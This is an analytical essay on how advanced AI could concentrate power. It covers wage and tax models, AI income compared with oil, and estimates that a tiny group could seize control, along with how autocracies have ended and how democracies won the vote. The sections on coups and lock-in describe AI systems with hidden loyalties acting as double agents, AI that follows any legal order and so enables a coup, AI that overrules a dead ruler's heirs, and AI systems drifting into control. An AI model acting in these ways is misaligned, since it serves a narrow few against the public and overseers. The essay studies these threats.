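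The amount of land, however, doesn't grow. If land has a weight of 0.1 in the formula, taken from capital's share, each tenfold increase in both workers and capital cuts wages by about 21%. Better technology could outweigh this, and Barnett thinks it may for many years, but he expects innovation to run into physical limits eventually. AI workers may also need less energy than a human body, so competition could push wages below what a person needs to buy food. Barnett puts the chance of this at one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century, though these odds are his guess and don't come from the model.

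*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes how wages depend on the speed of automation relative to the accumulation of capital. Wages keep growing if automation is slow enough, but if it outpaces the accumulation of capital, they stop growing and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a less gloomy result for wages but the same one for labour's share. Restrepo is a Yale economist who discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. In his model, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them.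 Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people.

In both kinds of work, a person's wage can't exceed the value of the computing power that could replace her. If that computing power would otherwise produce $30 an hour, she earns at most $30. That limit stays the same even as growing computing power keeps expanding the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that computing capacity could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second. All the human brains on Earth together perform about 10^28, by the highest estimate he gives for a single brain. At that capacity, labour's share of income would be practically zero.

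Restrepo nevertheless argues that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. He imagines a representative group of workers who move to a zone without AGI and produce just as people did before. If they could produce more there than they earned outside, the economy would not have been using them efficiently, which contradicts his assumption of competitive markets. As Restrepo acknowledges, the argument fails if workers in the zone have to compete with machines for land or other scarce resources, which is what Barnett worries about.

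Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would gain. Today's economy is already partly automated, and wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. Restrepo also assumes that people receive the full value of what their work adds, but Thompson and colleagues point out that the owners of AI could become rich enough to gain overwhelming political power, and might then change how the economy shares out income.

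Labour keeps its share of income if machines can never do some essential task. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), if physical work has a weight of 30% in production and part of it can't be automated at any cost, workers keep receiving 30% of income no matter how much computing power there is. They would also keep their leverage, since a strike by the people who did that task could stop the economy. But it is hard to name with confidence a task that is both essential and permanently beyond robots.

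A ruler's dependence on workers has more to do with labour's share of income than with whether wages rise or fall, though wages matter a great deal to the workers themselves. Restrepo and the pessimists largely agree about labour's share.

### A state that taxes data centres

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. The state taxes wages at 30% and owners' income at 15%. AI then raises output while total wages stay at 60, a simple version of Restrepo's result. The last column shows how much revenue the state loses if a crackdown on the population cuts wages by a fifth and does not change owners' income.

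| Output | Tax from wages | Tax from owners | Share of revenue from wages | Revenue lost in a crackdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 6 | 75% | 15% |
| 300 | 18 | 36 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 18 | 141 | 11% | 2.3% |

The state has gone from getting most of its revenue from workers to hardly needing them, although nobody has become poorer and no tax rate has changed. In the earlier example of an oil state, a crackdown cut the risk of losing power from 10% to 5%, and a ruler who cared only about revenue would give up as much as about 5.3% of it for that reduction. Such a ruler would leave his people alone in the first two rows of the table and crack down in the third.

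The result depends on the owners' income surviving the crackdown. If AI companies responded by moving some of their work abroad, cracking down would leave the ruler in the third row worse off once a little over 3% of the owners' income was lost. A ruler who relies on oil income faces less of this risk because oil fields can't be moved.

### How AI income differs from oil

| | Oil | AI |
|---|---|---|
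| Owner | Usually the state | Mostly private companies |
| Can it move abroad? | No | Buildings can't, but companies can send work to other data centres and install new chips elsewhere |
| Customers | Foreign buyers are enough | Foreign buyers are enough, and the ruler can also use it himself |
| Rivals | Can't copy an oil field | Can build a similar model |
| Skilled people | Few, often foreign | Few in a data centre, many in research and chip-making |
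| Lifespan | Fields run dry | Chips need replacing every few years, but AI keeps improving |

Competition may be the biggest problem for anyone who hopes to live on income from AI. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that since 2023 the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks. At that rate, if a company kept selling the same model for two years, the model's price would fall about 170-fold. AI companies can therefore earn large profits only by staying ahead of their competitors. If they can't, more of the income may go to the owners of chips, electricity and land.

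State ownership also secures AI wealth less well than oil wealth. Governments could seize foreign companies' oil wells and keep pumping. A government that seized an AI company would get its computers and current models, but the researchers could emigrate and foreign chip-makers could stop deliveries. The government would depend less on those researchers as AI took over more of the research.

Mass unemployment might also deprive AI companies of customers. The investor Marc Andreessen made a version of this argument, pointing out that Tesla wants to sell its cars to as many people as possible. Ng replied that Tesla sells few cars to people with no earning power. Drago and Laine think the economy could eventually do without ordinary consumers, because states and companies would buy from each other what they needed for territory, security or the colonisation of Mars. That is possible in principle,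 but most firms that buy AI today ultimately sell to households, so for some years a collapse in wages would hurt AI companies too.

AI suits a ruler much better than oil does in one respect. A ruler who relies on oil still has to pay guards and officials, whereas one who owns computing power could use some of it to do part of their work.

### Autocracies that host other people's AI

A ruler can earn money from leading AI models without developing them. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is building with American partners. Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions.

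A state earns much less from just hosting data centres than from selling oil. A data-centre campus that used five gigawatts all year and paid five cents per kilowatt-hour would spend about $2.2 billion on electricity. Three million barrels of oil a day, a little less than the Emirates produce, bring in about $77 billion a year at $70 a barrel. The state can also collect rent and taxes from the campus, but most of the value goes to whoever owns the chips and the models. Abu Dhabi seems to understand this, since its investment company MGX has bought stakes in OpenAI and xAI.

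A host also depends on foreigners. It needs American export licences to get the most advanced chips, and a foreign company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off the host's access. The population gains little from this dependence unless the foreigners use it on the population's behalf, and the American government may care more about keeping the chips out of China than about political prisoners.

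In a crisis, however, the ruler controls the buildings that house the chips. He could seize the chips and run openly available models on them to read his subjects' messages. These models would be somewhat worse than the best, but good enough for this. Hosting may therefore matter more because it puts computing power within reach of his police than because it brings in income.

### How far this had gone by late 2026

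No state depends on AI for its revenue yet. Drago and Laine suggest comparing states' revenue with Norway's, about 30% of which comes from oil, and Saudi Arabia's, about 75% of which does. In 2022, taxes on all companies, of which AI companies were a tiny part, made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Most rich states still depend on taxing people's work. According to a summary of Korinek's talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the "entire tax system assumes labor income exists". In the 2024 fiscal year, the US federal government got about 49% of its revenue from personal income tax and another 35% from payroll taxes, compared with 11% from corporate income tax. China relies less directly on wages. Personal income tax brings in less than a tenth of its tax revenue, and its largest tax is value-added tax. But households pay much of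 that tax when they spend their wages, so a collapse in wages would reduce the Chinese government's revenue too.

Some governments already get a large share of their revenue from technology companies. Ireland gets more than a quarter of its tax revenue from corporation tax, much of it from a few American multinationals, though little of their profit has come from AI. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, gets more than a third of its general revenue from them and has used the money to reduce the tax on homes. When residents complained about noise and power lines, the elected board ended the automatic right to build data centres in much of the county. The county depended less on residents' taxes, but they could still vote the board out. It is a weak test of how a national government would act, though, because it has no army and is subject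 to Virginia's laws and courts.

Labour's share of income has been falling in the United States, but AI can't explain most of the decline. The share in businesses outside farming fell from roughly 63% around 2000 to 57% in the early 2010s, long before firms used language models, and was about 54% in late 2025. At the end of 2025, about 80% of Americans aged 25 to 54 still had jobs, close to the highest level in two decades. This average could hide the early stages that Drago and Laine predict, since a firm can stop hiring graduates without cutting the jobs of people it already employs.

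About 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, and many used it only to help existing staff. In his June 2026 policy essay, Amodei still described significant and lasting job losses as a "decent possibility".

Computing power also limits how many workers AI could replace. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if the agents use leading models, or billions if they use efficient open models. The world has about 3.5 billion workers, though an agent can work around the clock and may be much faster than a person.

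Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that humans would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks computer-vision systems could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Epoch AI reports costs falling much faster than that, but its figures cover benchmark questions in maths, science and games. They don't include the cost of installing cameras in a bakery and connecting them to its ovens.

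### Transfers

If the optimistic growth models are right, society could easily afford to support people who have no work. In the example economy with an output of 1,000, doubling everyone's wages from public funds would cost about 6% of the owners' income. Korinek argues that a "small sliver" of the new output would be enough to compensate workers. Amodei suggests that taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

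Drago and Laine doubt that governments would provide a generous basic income. Jobs may disappear before robots bring the explosive growth that could pay for it, and a state that taxed its AI companies heavily might fall behind its rivals. They also cite the history *The Great Leveler*, which concludes that large falls in inequality have always followed total war, revolution, state collapse or a pandemic. Their deeper objection is that the recipients would depend on the goodwill of people who no longer needed them.

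In an open society, people can receive large transfers for decades without being economically useful, as retired people do. Their labour brings the treasury almost nothing, yet pensions are among the largest items in most rich democracies' budgets. Pensions have political support because retired people vote and younger voters expect to grow old themselves. But a basic income would have to survive with far fewer workers paying for it, and the owners of the AI might have much more money to spend on politics.

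The record of autocracies is less reassuring. Drago and Laine cite work by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine think AI surveillance and drones could remove those threats.

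### Ownership

People who owned part of the AI economy would not have to ask for a share of it every year. Amodei mentions universal capital accounts, which would give every citizen investments. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect most people to become vastly better off even as wages collapse, partly because people also have income from investments. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Investment income would also help some people much more than others, since the poorer half of American households own only about 1% of the country's shares.

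Giving everyone shares once may not be enough. In the early 1990s Russia handed nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people were poor and sold their vouchers for very little, and within a few years a small number of insiders controlled the most valuable firms. Capital accounts would probably need limits on selling.

Shares are somewhat safer than annual payments. A government can let a benefit lose value to inflation without attracting much attention, but taking away shares means confiscating property, which alarms rich owners and foreign investors as well as ordinary citizens. Owning shares protects people only where courts can stop the government. The Russian state took Mikhail Khodorkovsky's oil company when he was the richest man in the country, and a citizen with a small capital account would have much less power to resist.

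### Keeping people productive

Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more useful instead of replacing them, and eventually AI that serves individual users. Ng also recommends cheaper tools and wider training. Unlike transfers, these measures would preserve people's leverage as well as their income, because others would still need their work.

Giving workers better AI tools can succeed only as long as a person with AI does better than AI alone. In Restrepo's model, even a worker with excellent tools can't earn more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace her. Better tools may therefore slow the transition without changing where the economy ends up.

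Amodei proposes tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and wage insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job. These could soften a sudden shock. But if the state pays firms to keep people whose work has no value, it is making a transfer, much as Gulf governments do when they employ citizens they don't need. The employees would have no more leverage than people on a basic income, though they might find their lives more satisfying.

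Drago and Laine admit that better institutions alone won't be stable, because the incentives that undermine institutions may take effect while governments are still building them. This is a strong reason to create capital accounts early. While most revenue still comes from wages, taxpayers can make a government pay attention. If they wait until AI supplies most of the revenue, they will have to rely on their votes or on the government's fear of what they might do.

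## How few people could end up in control, and for how long

A ruler who lives on income from data centres and keeps order with machines could ignore his own subjects, but he would still have to deal with other governments, foreign companies and whoever sells him chips. Writers who warn of "extreme" concentration of power mean something larger, where a handful of people decide what happens to nearly everyone and nobody can remove them. Such a group would need a lasting lead over the rest of the world.

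### What counts as extreme

Power is still fairly spread out by some measures. Hadshar notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns as much as 1% of it, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. She defines the danger as AI letting a small group gain huge, unchecked power over everyone else, without specifying how small the group would be or how long its power would last.

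Stead and Hobbs use a stricter definition in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. AI must help one actor or a small group acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and their rule must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) instead asks whether fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future.

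| Imagined outcome | Hadshar | Stead and Hobbs | nonplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictator with a machine army rules one mid-sized country for good | No | No | No |
| Plotters in the leading AI state dominate the world but fall after five years | Yes | No | No |
| A party of 10,000 officials rules the world for good | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| AI systems run the world and no human is in charge | No | No | No |

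The dictator in the first row no longer needs soldiers, officials or taxpayers, but he meets none of the definitions because most of the world's people live outside his country. A low estimate for extreme concentration would therefore not show that rule like his is unlikely.

### Seizing power on purpose

Forethought expects AI to make coups easier because leaders could build machines loyal only to them, hide loyalty to themselves in machines that others trust, or keep the strongest AI systems for themselves. Either kind of loyal machine is useful to plotters only once the army or the government has started to rely on it, but exclusive access to the best AI could help much earlier.

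Forethought calculates that if AI systems ran as efficiently as a human brain, one company could run one to ten billion copies by 2030. They would work around the clock, about five times as many hours as a person, and so do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. That efficiency assumption matters a lot, since Epoch AI estimated only tens or hundreds of millions of agents for leading models. But even that many would give plotters a far larger staff than any such group has ever had, without the risk that one of them would talk to a journalist.

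Plotters could use this workforce to design new weapons, to hack armed machines that the state already owns, or to find gaps in the constitution and plan a propaganda campaign. Designing a weapon may take days, but building thousands takes factories, materials and months in which somebody may notice. Hacking existing machines avoids the need to manufacture weapons, but it achieves little against an army of people with rifles. This danger therefore grows as the army automates, even if it builds every machine to obey the law.

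The methods also reinforce one another. A head of state could ask a superhuman adviser which loyal systems he could deploy without his officials blocking them, and a chief executive could use superior AI to hide a system's loyalty from auditors. Some of the groundwork might be laid by people who don't intend a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction. Some staff ask for ethical limits as well, but managers, thinking only of productivity, reject them because they would slow the work down. The AI engineer later carries out instructions that are legal but make a coup possible.

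### Drifting into it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without anyone plotting to take it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people's work and thought. If machines supply that work and thought instead, both kinds of influence weaken.

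Several pressures would lead employers to replace people with AI, besides the competition between firms that Drago and Laine describe. An expert takes years to train, but a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing. Employers must also follow rules on pay and safety for human staff, and few such rules cover AI. People who expect machines to take over an occupation stop training for it, which leaves fewer humans able to do it.

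Governments might resist, but AI companies would use their growing income to influence laws and public opinion, and the resulting laws would help them grow further. Hadshar warned about this kind of change in a series of interviews with 80,000 Hours. She said society might also lose its ability to understand what was happening, because events moved too fast or because powerful people deliberately caused confusion.

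Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, if people's income doubles while the whole economy grows fiftyfold, people who once received all the income now receive 4% of it. They live better than before, but whoever receives the other 96% decides what the economy builds. In the absolute case, the owners of AI, or AI systems themselves, outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

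The paper relies more on argument than on evidence. It notes that consumers account for about 70% of US spending and workers receive about 60% of US income. These figures show how much the economy relies on people now, but not what would happen if it no longer did. Norway's experience with oil suggests that a society with strong institutions can resist the pressure for decades.

Power might drift to AI systems until no human is in control. Kulveit and colleagues think these systems could end up making decisions too fast and too complicated for even their owners to oversee. By contrast, Qureshi reports that Hadshar thinks a small elite could gain extreme power without a coup, because checks and balances that evolved at human speed might not restrain a vast AI workforce.

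A gradual change could also make it easier for someone to seize power deliberately later. Suppose a government automates its ministries over 20 years, simply to save money, and cuts the number of officials from 50,000 to 500. A later president who wants to rule outside the law would then have only 500 officials to win over or dismiss.

### Who could end up in control

A head of government already commands the army and the police but doesn't own the best AI. In a democracy, courts, a legislature and the end of his term also limit his power. A company leader has the AI but no soldiers, and his own government can arrest him.

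*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes how a company might overcome this weakness. As AI-run cyberattacks, fraud and drones become too fast for people to handle, police and armies will need AI to defend against them. If one company's AI is far better than any other, they will need its AI even to protect themselves from that company. If the chief executive had secretly trained the AI to obey him, he would in effect have double agents throughout the government. He could also refuse to sell the best systems and use them to develop weapons that threaten the army.

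A company has ruled a large population before. Investor.bg's *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, which retells a Bloomberg column by Gautam Mukunda, describes how Britain's East India Company collected taxes, coined money and ran courts in India. Its army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's, swore loyalty to the company rather than the Crown. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned the company's shares or took payments from it. Britain took over its lands and army only after the uprising of 1857, more than 90 years after the company gained the right to tax Bengal. The uprising began among the company's own Indian soldiers, and a company that used obedient machines instead of soldiers would not face that danger.

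Military officers have the longest record of seizing power, and Forethought includes them among the most likely plotters. A general with armed machines would have fewer officers to persuade. But an automated army might take orders directly from the head of state, or depend on a company for software updates, so generals could lose their advantage. Generals are most dangerous where a state buys armed machines and lets a few generals control all of them.

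An existing autocrat no longer has to overcome the courts and the voters, but he still needs a lead in AI. Forethought treats the United States as the current leader and China as a possible successor. A Chinese lead might put very few people in charge, since the Communist Party's Politburo usually has about 25 members and one man dominates it. To control the future, China's leaders would also have to overpower or outgrow the rest of the world, including several states with nuclear weapons.

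*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes a September 2026 interview in which the head of Anthropic said he feared that one government could abuse AI "just as easily as a single company could". Most of the arguments point to governments as more likely to succeed, because they already command soldiers.

### The estimates of November 2026

On 26 November 2026, nonplus estimated a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, meaning that AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend.

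Heads of government account for most of that probability. nonplus considers two routes the most likely: an autocracy could take the lead in AI from the democracies, or a democracy's head of government could join forces with a leading AI company. The head of government would supply the soldiers and the company would supply the AI. Routes that involve a company leader alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's government can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

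Someone who doubts the assumptions should estimate a lower overall probability. If superintelligence has a 70% chance of arriving this century, and developers then have a 60% chance of solving alignment, there is a 42% chance of both. The chance that both happen and a tiny group takes control is then just under 10%.

These figures are one person's judgements. nonplus combined direct guesses about each route with a simple model built on more detailed guesses, and gave wide ranges. Small changes in such inputs can change the result a great deal. For example, if a route has four steps, each with a 60% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones did, the whole route has a 13% chance. At 50% per step the chance is 6%, and at 70% it is 24%. It would be hard to justify choosing 60% over 50% or 70% for something that has never happened. The post also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, so it is not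 an independent check on Forethought's report.

*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, another post on the same forum, is much more pessimistic. It puts the chance that current trends lead to stable autocracy at over 50%. Its simulation suggests that the time to intervene runs out around 2027, though its author expects parts of the post to be wrong. An autocracy could involve thousands of powerful people, so the two estimates don't strictly conflict.

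The comparison between routes is probably the most useful part of nonplus's estimates. It relies on the claim that a government would notice a company's bid for power in time, which others can examine. If that claim is true, a low figure is right for the company routes, but 8% may be too low if the government would by then need the company's AI to defend itself, as Cotra fears.

### What could stop one leader from pulling ahead

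Rival companies would make it harder for one company's chief executive to seize power. Cotra writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, so a chief executive who plotted against the state would face opponents with AI almost as good as his own. This protection weakens if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another when AI makes its research ten times as fast. The rival gets the same speedup three months later, but by then the leader is ahead by 30 months of ordinary progress, and it could be too late to stop it. Cotra adds that trying to keep several companies level has a drawback, because a tight race leaves them less time to make AI safe.

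Rival companies also offer little protection against a head of government who can give orders to all of them. Rival states may stop each other from ruling the world, but Amodei argued that they would not protect each other's subjects.

Copying spreads AI more widely. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that openly available models were about four months behind the best, a lead that seems too short for anyone to conquer the world. Page describes a hopeful scenario in which AI spreads knowledge cheaply and fairly equally, and citizens use it to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' earlier statements.

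But a company can keep its strongest model unreleased, so outsiders may not know how far behind they are. A model also needs computers to run on, and these are much harder to copy. A side with a thousand times as many chips would have the advantage even if its rival had the same model. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

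Dictators can use open models too, and a slightly outdated one is good enough for reading their subjects' messages. So although copying models is a fairly good safeguard against one group dominating everyone, it does little to stop many rulers from each dominating their own people.

Governments have considerable power over companies for now. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and that Anthropic shut the models off for every customer until the department lifted the order on 30 June. A company that obeys such an order from its own government is not close to ruling the country. But the government's authority is no safeguard if it comes to rely on the company for its defence, or if the person seizing power is the head of government,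 who could use that authority to take over the company's AI. One commenter on Cotra's essay considered a takeover by the head of government much more likely than a company overpowering the state.

Finally, institutions adopt new technology slowly. An army takes years to test and buy equipment, and loyal machines can't take over a ministry that still runs on paper. The delay could vanish in a war, when generals who had hesitated to deploy untested robots may fear losing without them. Slow adoption would not stop plotters who had exclusive access to superhuman AI and could build their own weapons. It would slow a gradual loss of control without preventing it, though voters would have more elections in which to object.

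### How autocracies have ended

Even if a small group won control, others might remove it, as they have removed most dictators. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
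| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The count leaves out natural deaths and orderly handovers. It also covers leaders, not regimes, and a coup often replaces one dictator with another. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright looked at regimes in *The Digital Dictators* (2020). Coups ended about a third of the dictatorships that collapsed between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended about 16%. Coups ended only about 9% of those that collapsed between 2001 and 2017, and mass movements ended about twice as many as coups did.

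They also found that the typical dictatorship ruled for around ten years before 2000 and for nearly 25 years since. Since 2000, the dictatorships that survived have used more digital repression than those that fell. Technology may have helped them survive, but richer and better-organised governments can buy more technology and can also last longer without it. Many fragile dictatorships had also fallen at the end of the Cold War, so those that remained were sturdier.

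In a simple model where a regime has the same chance of falling every year, one that lasts ten years on average has a yearly risk of 10%, and one that lasts 25 years has a yearly risk of 4%. If AI completely prevented coups and protests, which caused about half the collapses before 2000, the yearly risk would fall from 10% to about 5%, and the average regime would last 20 years instead of ten. A regime would need a yearly risk below 0.7% to have an even chance of surviving a century, and below 0.07% to have an even chance of surviving a thousand years.

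AI would therefore have to block almost every way of losing power, not just the most common ones. But these ways are connected. Many rulers accept election defeat because they fear that if they refused, the army wouldn't fire on the crowds. A ruler with machines that will fire on crowds has less to fear from protesters, voters and generals.

### What AI would change

Coups by insiders would probably become rarer. Gunitsky, who wrote an article on this with the security expert Bruce Schneier, explains that AI could help an autocrat watch his subordinates and replace them. The autocrat would then no longer have to choose between loyalty and competence in his ministries and army.

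Officials can obstruct efforts to monitor them, as they did in China. A system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials being monitored. A ruler who still needs his bureaucrats can't always monitor them so closely, so this kind of system may work only after he has replaced many of them.

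If 24 people share control of the machines, they have to fear each other. La Boétie's tyrant needed thousands of helpers, most of whom could do him little harm on their own, whereas any of the 24 might be able to lock out the rest. They could require several members to approve every important order, but then the group could split or deadlock. One person may eventually remove the others.

Surveillance and machine guards would make protest less dangerous for the ruler, but protesters could still hurt him if he needed workers or the goodwill of foreign governments.

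Autocrats also sometimes lose elections they expected to win. In December 2016 the Gambia's president, Yahya Jammeh, lost after 22 years in power. He conceded, then changed his mind, and left in January only after troops from neighbouring countries had crossed the border. Surveillance could show a ruler like him that he would lose, in time to avoid holding the election, and a guard of machines that obeyed him would let him ignore the result. But foreign troops forced Jammeh out, not his own army, and a few thousand machines might not have stopped those troops.

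No dictator has been able to avoid death, but a dictator's death seldom brings down the regime. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that about nine in ten of their regimes survived them. In his 2008 chapter *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan nevertheless called succession a serious weakness of regimes that try to control nearly every part of life. A leader's death has often changed how harshly a regime rules, even when the same people continued to benefit from it. Stalin's successors ended his mass terror, and Mao's dismantled much of his economic system, but their parties stayed in power.

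A ruler might leave AI systems behind to pursue his aims after he dies, which Stead and Hobbs call "values lock-in". The systems would have to be able to overrule his heirs, who could otherwise retrain them. But a ruler who gave machines authority over every living person would have to trust them not to use it against him. He could arrange for their authority to begin at his death, but his heirs would then have a strong reason to find and disable the arrangement beforehand. Caplan suggested that medicine could greatly extend a leader's life, which would postpone the problem.

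Foreign armies removed relatively few dictators, but they ended some of the worst regimes, including Hitler's in Germany and Pol Pot's in Cambodia. AI could make a dictatorship harder to defeat, because its ruler would no longer have to choose incompetent generals. But he still risks losing a war if other states have similar AI. That risk disappears only if his state is so far ahead that nobody can challenge it, or if there are no other states.

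Caplan thought that independent countries also threaten totalitarian rule in peacetime. Soviet leaders could see that the West was richer, and in the 1980s some of them lost faith in their own system. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall, and 25% if only one country remains. These are guesses too, made before modern AI, but the gap between the last two fits the Soviet history, which suggests that a more successful country nearby could threaten even a ruler who can silence everyone at home.

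### Chips, electricity and engineers

An automated autocracy would also have weaknesses that older ones lacked. Gunitsky compares its engineers to Rome's Praetorian Guard, which protected the emperors and sometimes chose them. The engineers' work would be too technical for the ruler to judge, and they would decide what his systems report to him. When Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries marched on Moscow in 2023, Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. Engineers who had made a deal with a future rebel could delay alerts about the revolt by a few hours.

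A few engineers can run such a system, but Gunitsky argues that the ruler has to keep many more content because he can't know in advance which ones he will need. When computer specialists fled Russia in 2022, the government deferred conscription for those who stayed, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes. The specialists gained these privileges because they were needed, but did not use them to restrain the government.

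Autocracies that rent their AI from abroad also depend on foreign engineers. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the large data centre in Abu Dhabi under American law. A government running half its work on the two models that Anthropic switched off in June 2026 would have had to find a substitute immediately. A cautious ruler would keep an open model in reserve on his own computers.

Those computers wear out, so a foreign government could also weaken him slowly by refusing to sell him new chips. If 15% of his chips failed every year and he could not replace them, he would still have about half of them after four years. An embargo could weaken his rule over a decade, but it would be too slow to protect a crowd that his police were about to attack.

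Opponents could act faster by cutting off the electricity. A data centre needs a large and constant supply, so power workers could shut it down. An enemy could also bomb it far more easily than it could find thousands of policemen scattered across a country. The ruler can build his own generators and divide his computers between several sites, but each site needs guards and technicians he has to trust.

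These needs limit a minor dictator much more than they would limit the rulers of the world's leading AI state. Even the leading state currently relies on factories in Taiwan and on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A small group would have to control this whole supply chain, or build another at home, to rule without depending on foreigners. To avoid depending on anyone at all, it would also need machines that could run the factories, repair the power stations and train the AI systems that would replace them. Gunitsky doubts that AI will stop needing its engineers in the foreseeable future, but a prominent AI researcher he spoke to was convinced that it soon would.

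## Why open societies are exposed, and what could protect them

People in open societies have more to lose from AI than people in autocracies, because they can still replace their rulers. How exposed these societies are depends partly on why rulers accepted being replaceable. If rulers gave people the vote because they needed soldiers and workers, later rulers might take it back once machines can do the fighting and the work. If democracy lasts because people believe in it, or because it has made them rich, machines may threaten it less.

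### Mass armies and the vote

Before railways, an army of several million men would have starved, because soldiers had to bring their food by wagon or take it from the land they crossed. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) argue that railways removed this limit. In 1859 France became the first country to make significant use of railways in war, and great powers could later mobilize a tenth of their people. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made such large armies less useful.

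Onorato and colleagues compared the wartime armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies were about two million men larger after 1859 and shrank by about 1.2 million after 1970. They did not grow significantly after the French Revolution, which many scholars credit with creating the mass army. The results depend partly on the two world wars. Cruise missiles also arrived in the same era as nuclear weapons, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

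The study explains the size of armies rather than the spread of democracy. The democracies it covers had a larger share of their people in their armies, perhaps because voters were more willing to fight, but this does not show that mass armies made those countries democratic.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested that claim more directly. In countries where some men still lacked the vote, they found 47 occasions when governments extended it to more men. Without conscription, the chance of an extension in a given year was about 1.5%, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime. Over a four-year war, a country with conscription would have a 40% chance of extending the vote, compared with 6% for a country without it.

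Conscripts could have won the vote because the state needed their consent, or because rulers feared that thousands of armed men might turn on them. If fear was the reason, we would expect rulers to have made their biggest concessions when the army came home, and to have conceded more than the vote. Ingesson and colleagues found no sign that conscription led to democracy in general, even just after wars. Their results suggest that conscripts gained the vote because the state needed them.

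The vote did not always give men much power. Bismarck gave German men the vote in 1871, after a war that conscripts had fought, but the emperor still chose the chancellor. Conscription also did nothing to protect democracies from coups.

Women rarely served as conscripts, and Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and votes for women. But Hicks found in *War and the political zeitgeist* (2013) that countries that fought foreign wars in the twentieth century were more than twice as likely to give women the vote afterwards. Women's wartime work may explain this, as it largely did in Britain in 1918.

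People can evidently keep the vote after the state stops needing them as soldiers. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960, the United States ended its draft in 1973, and both remained democracies. The United States had lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men for Vietnam, and it did not raise the age when the draft ended. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has held free elections ever since. But all these governments still needed police, officials and taxpayers, and no democracy has yet done without all of them at once.

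### Giving people the vote to prevent a revolution

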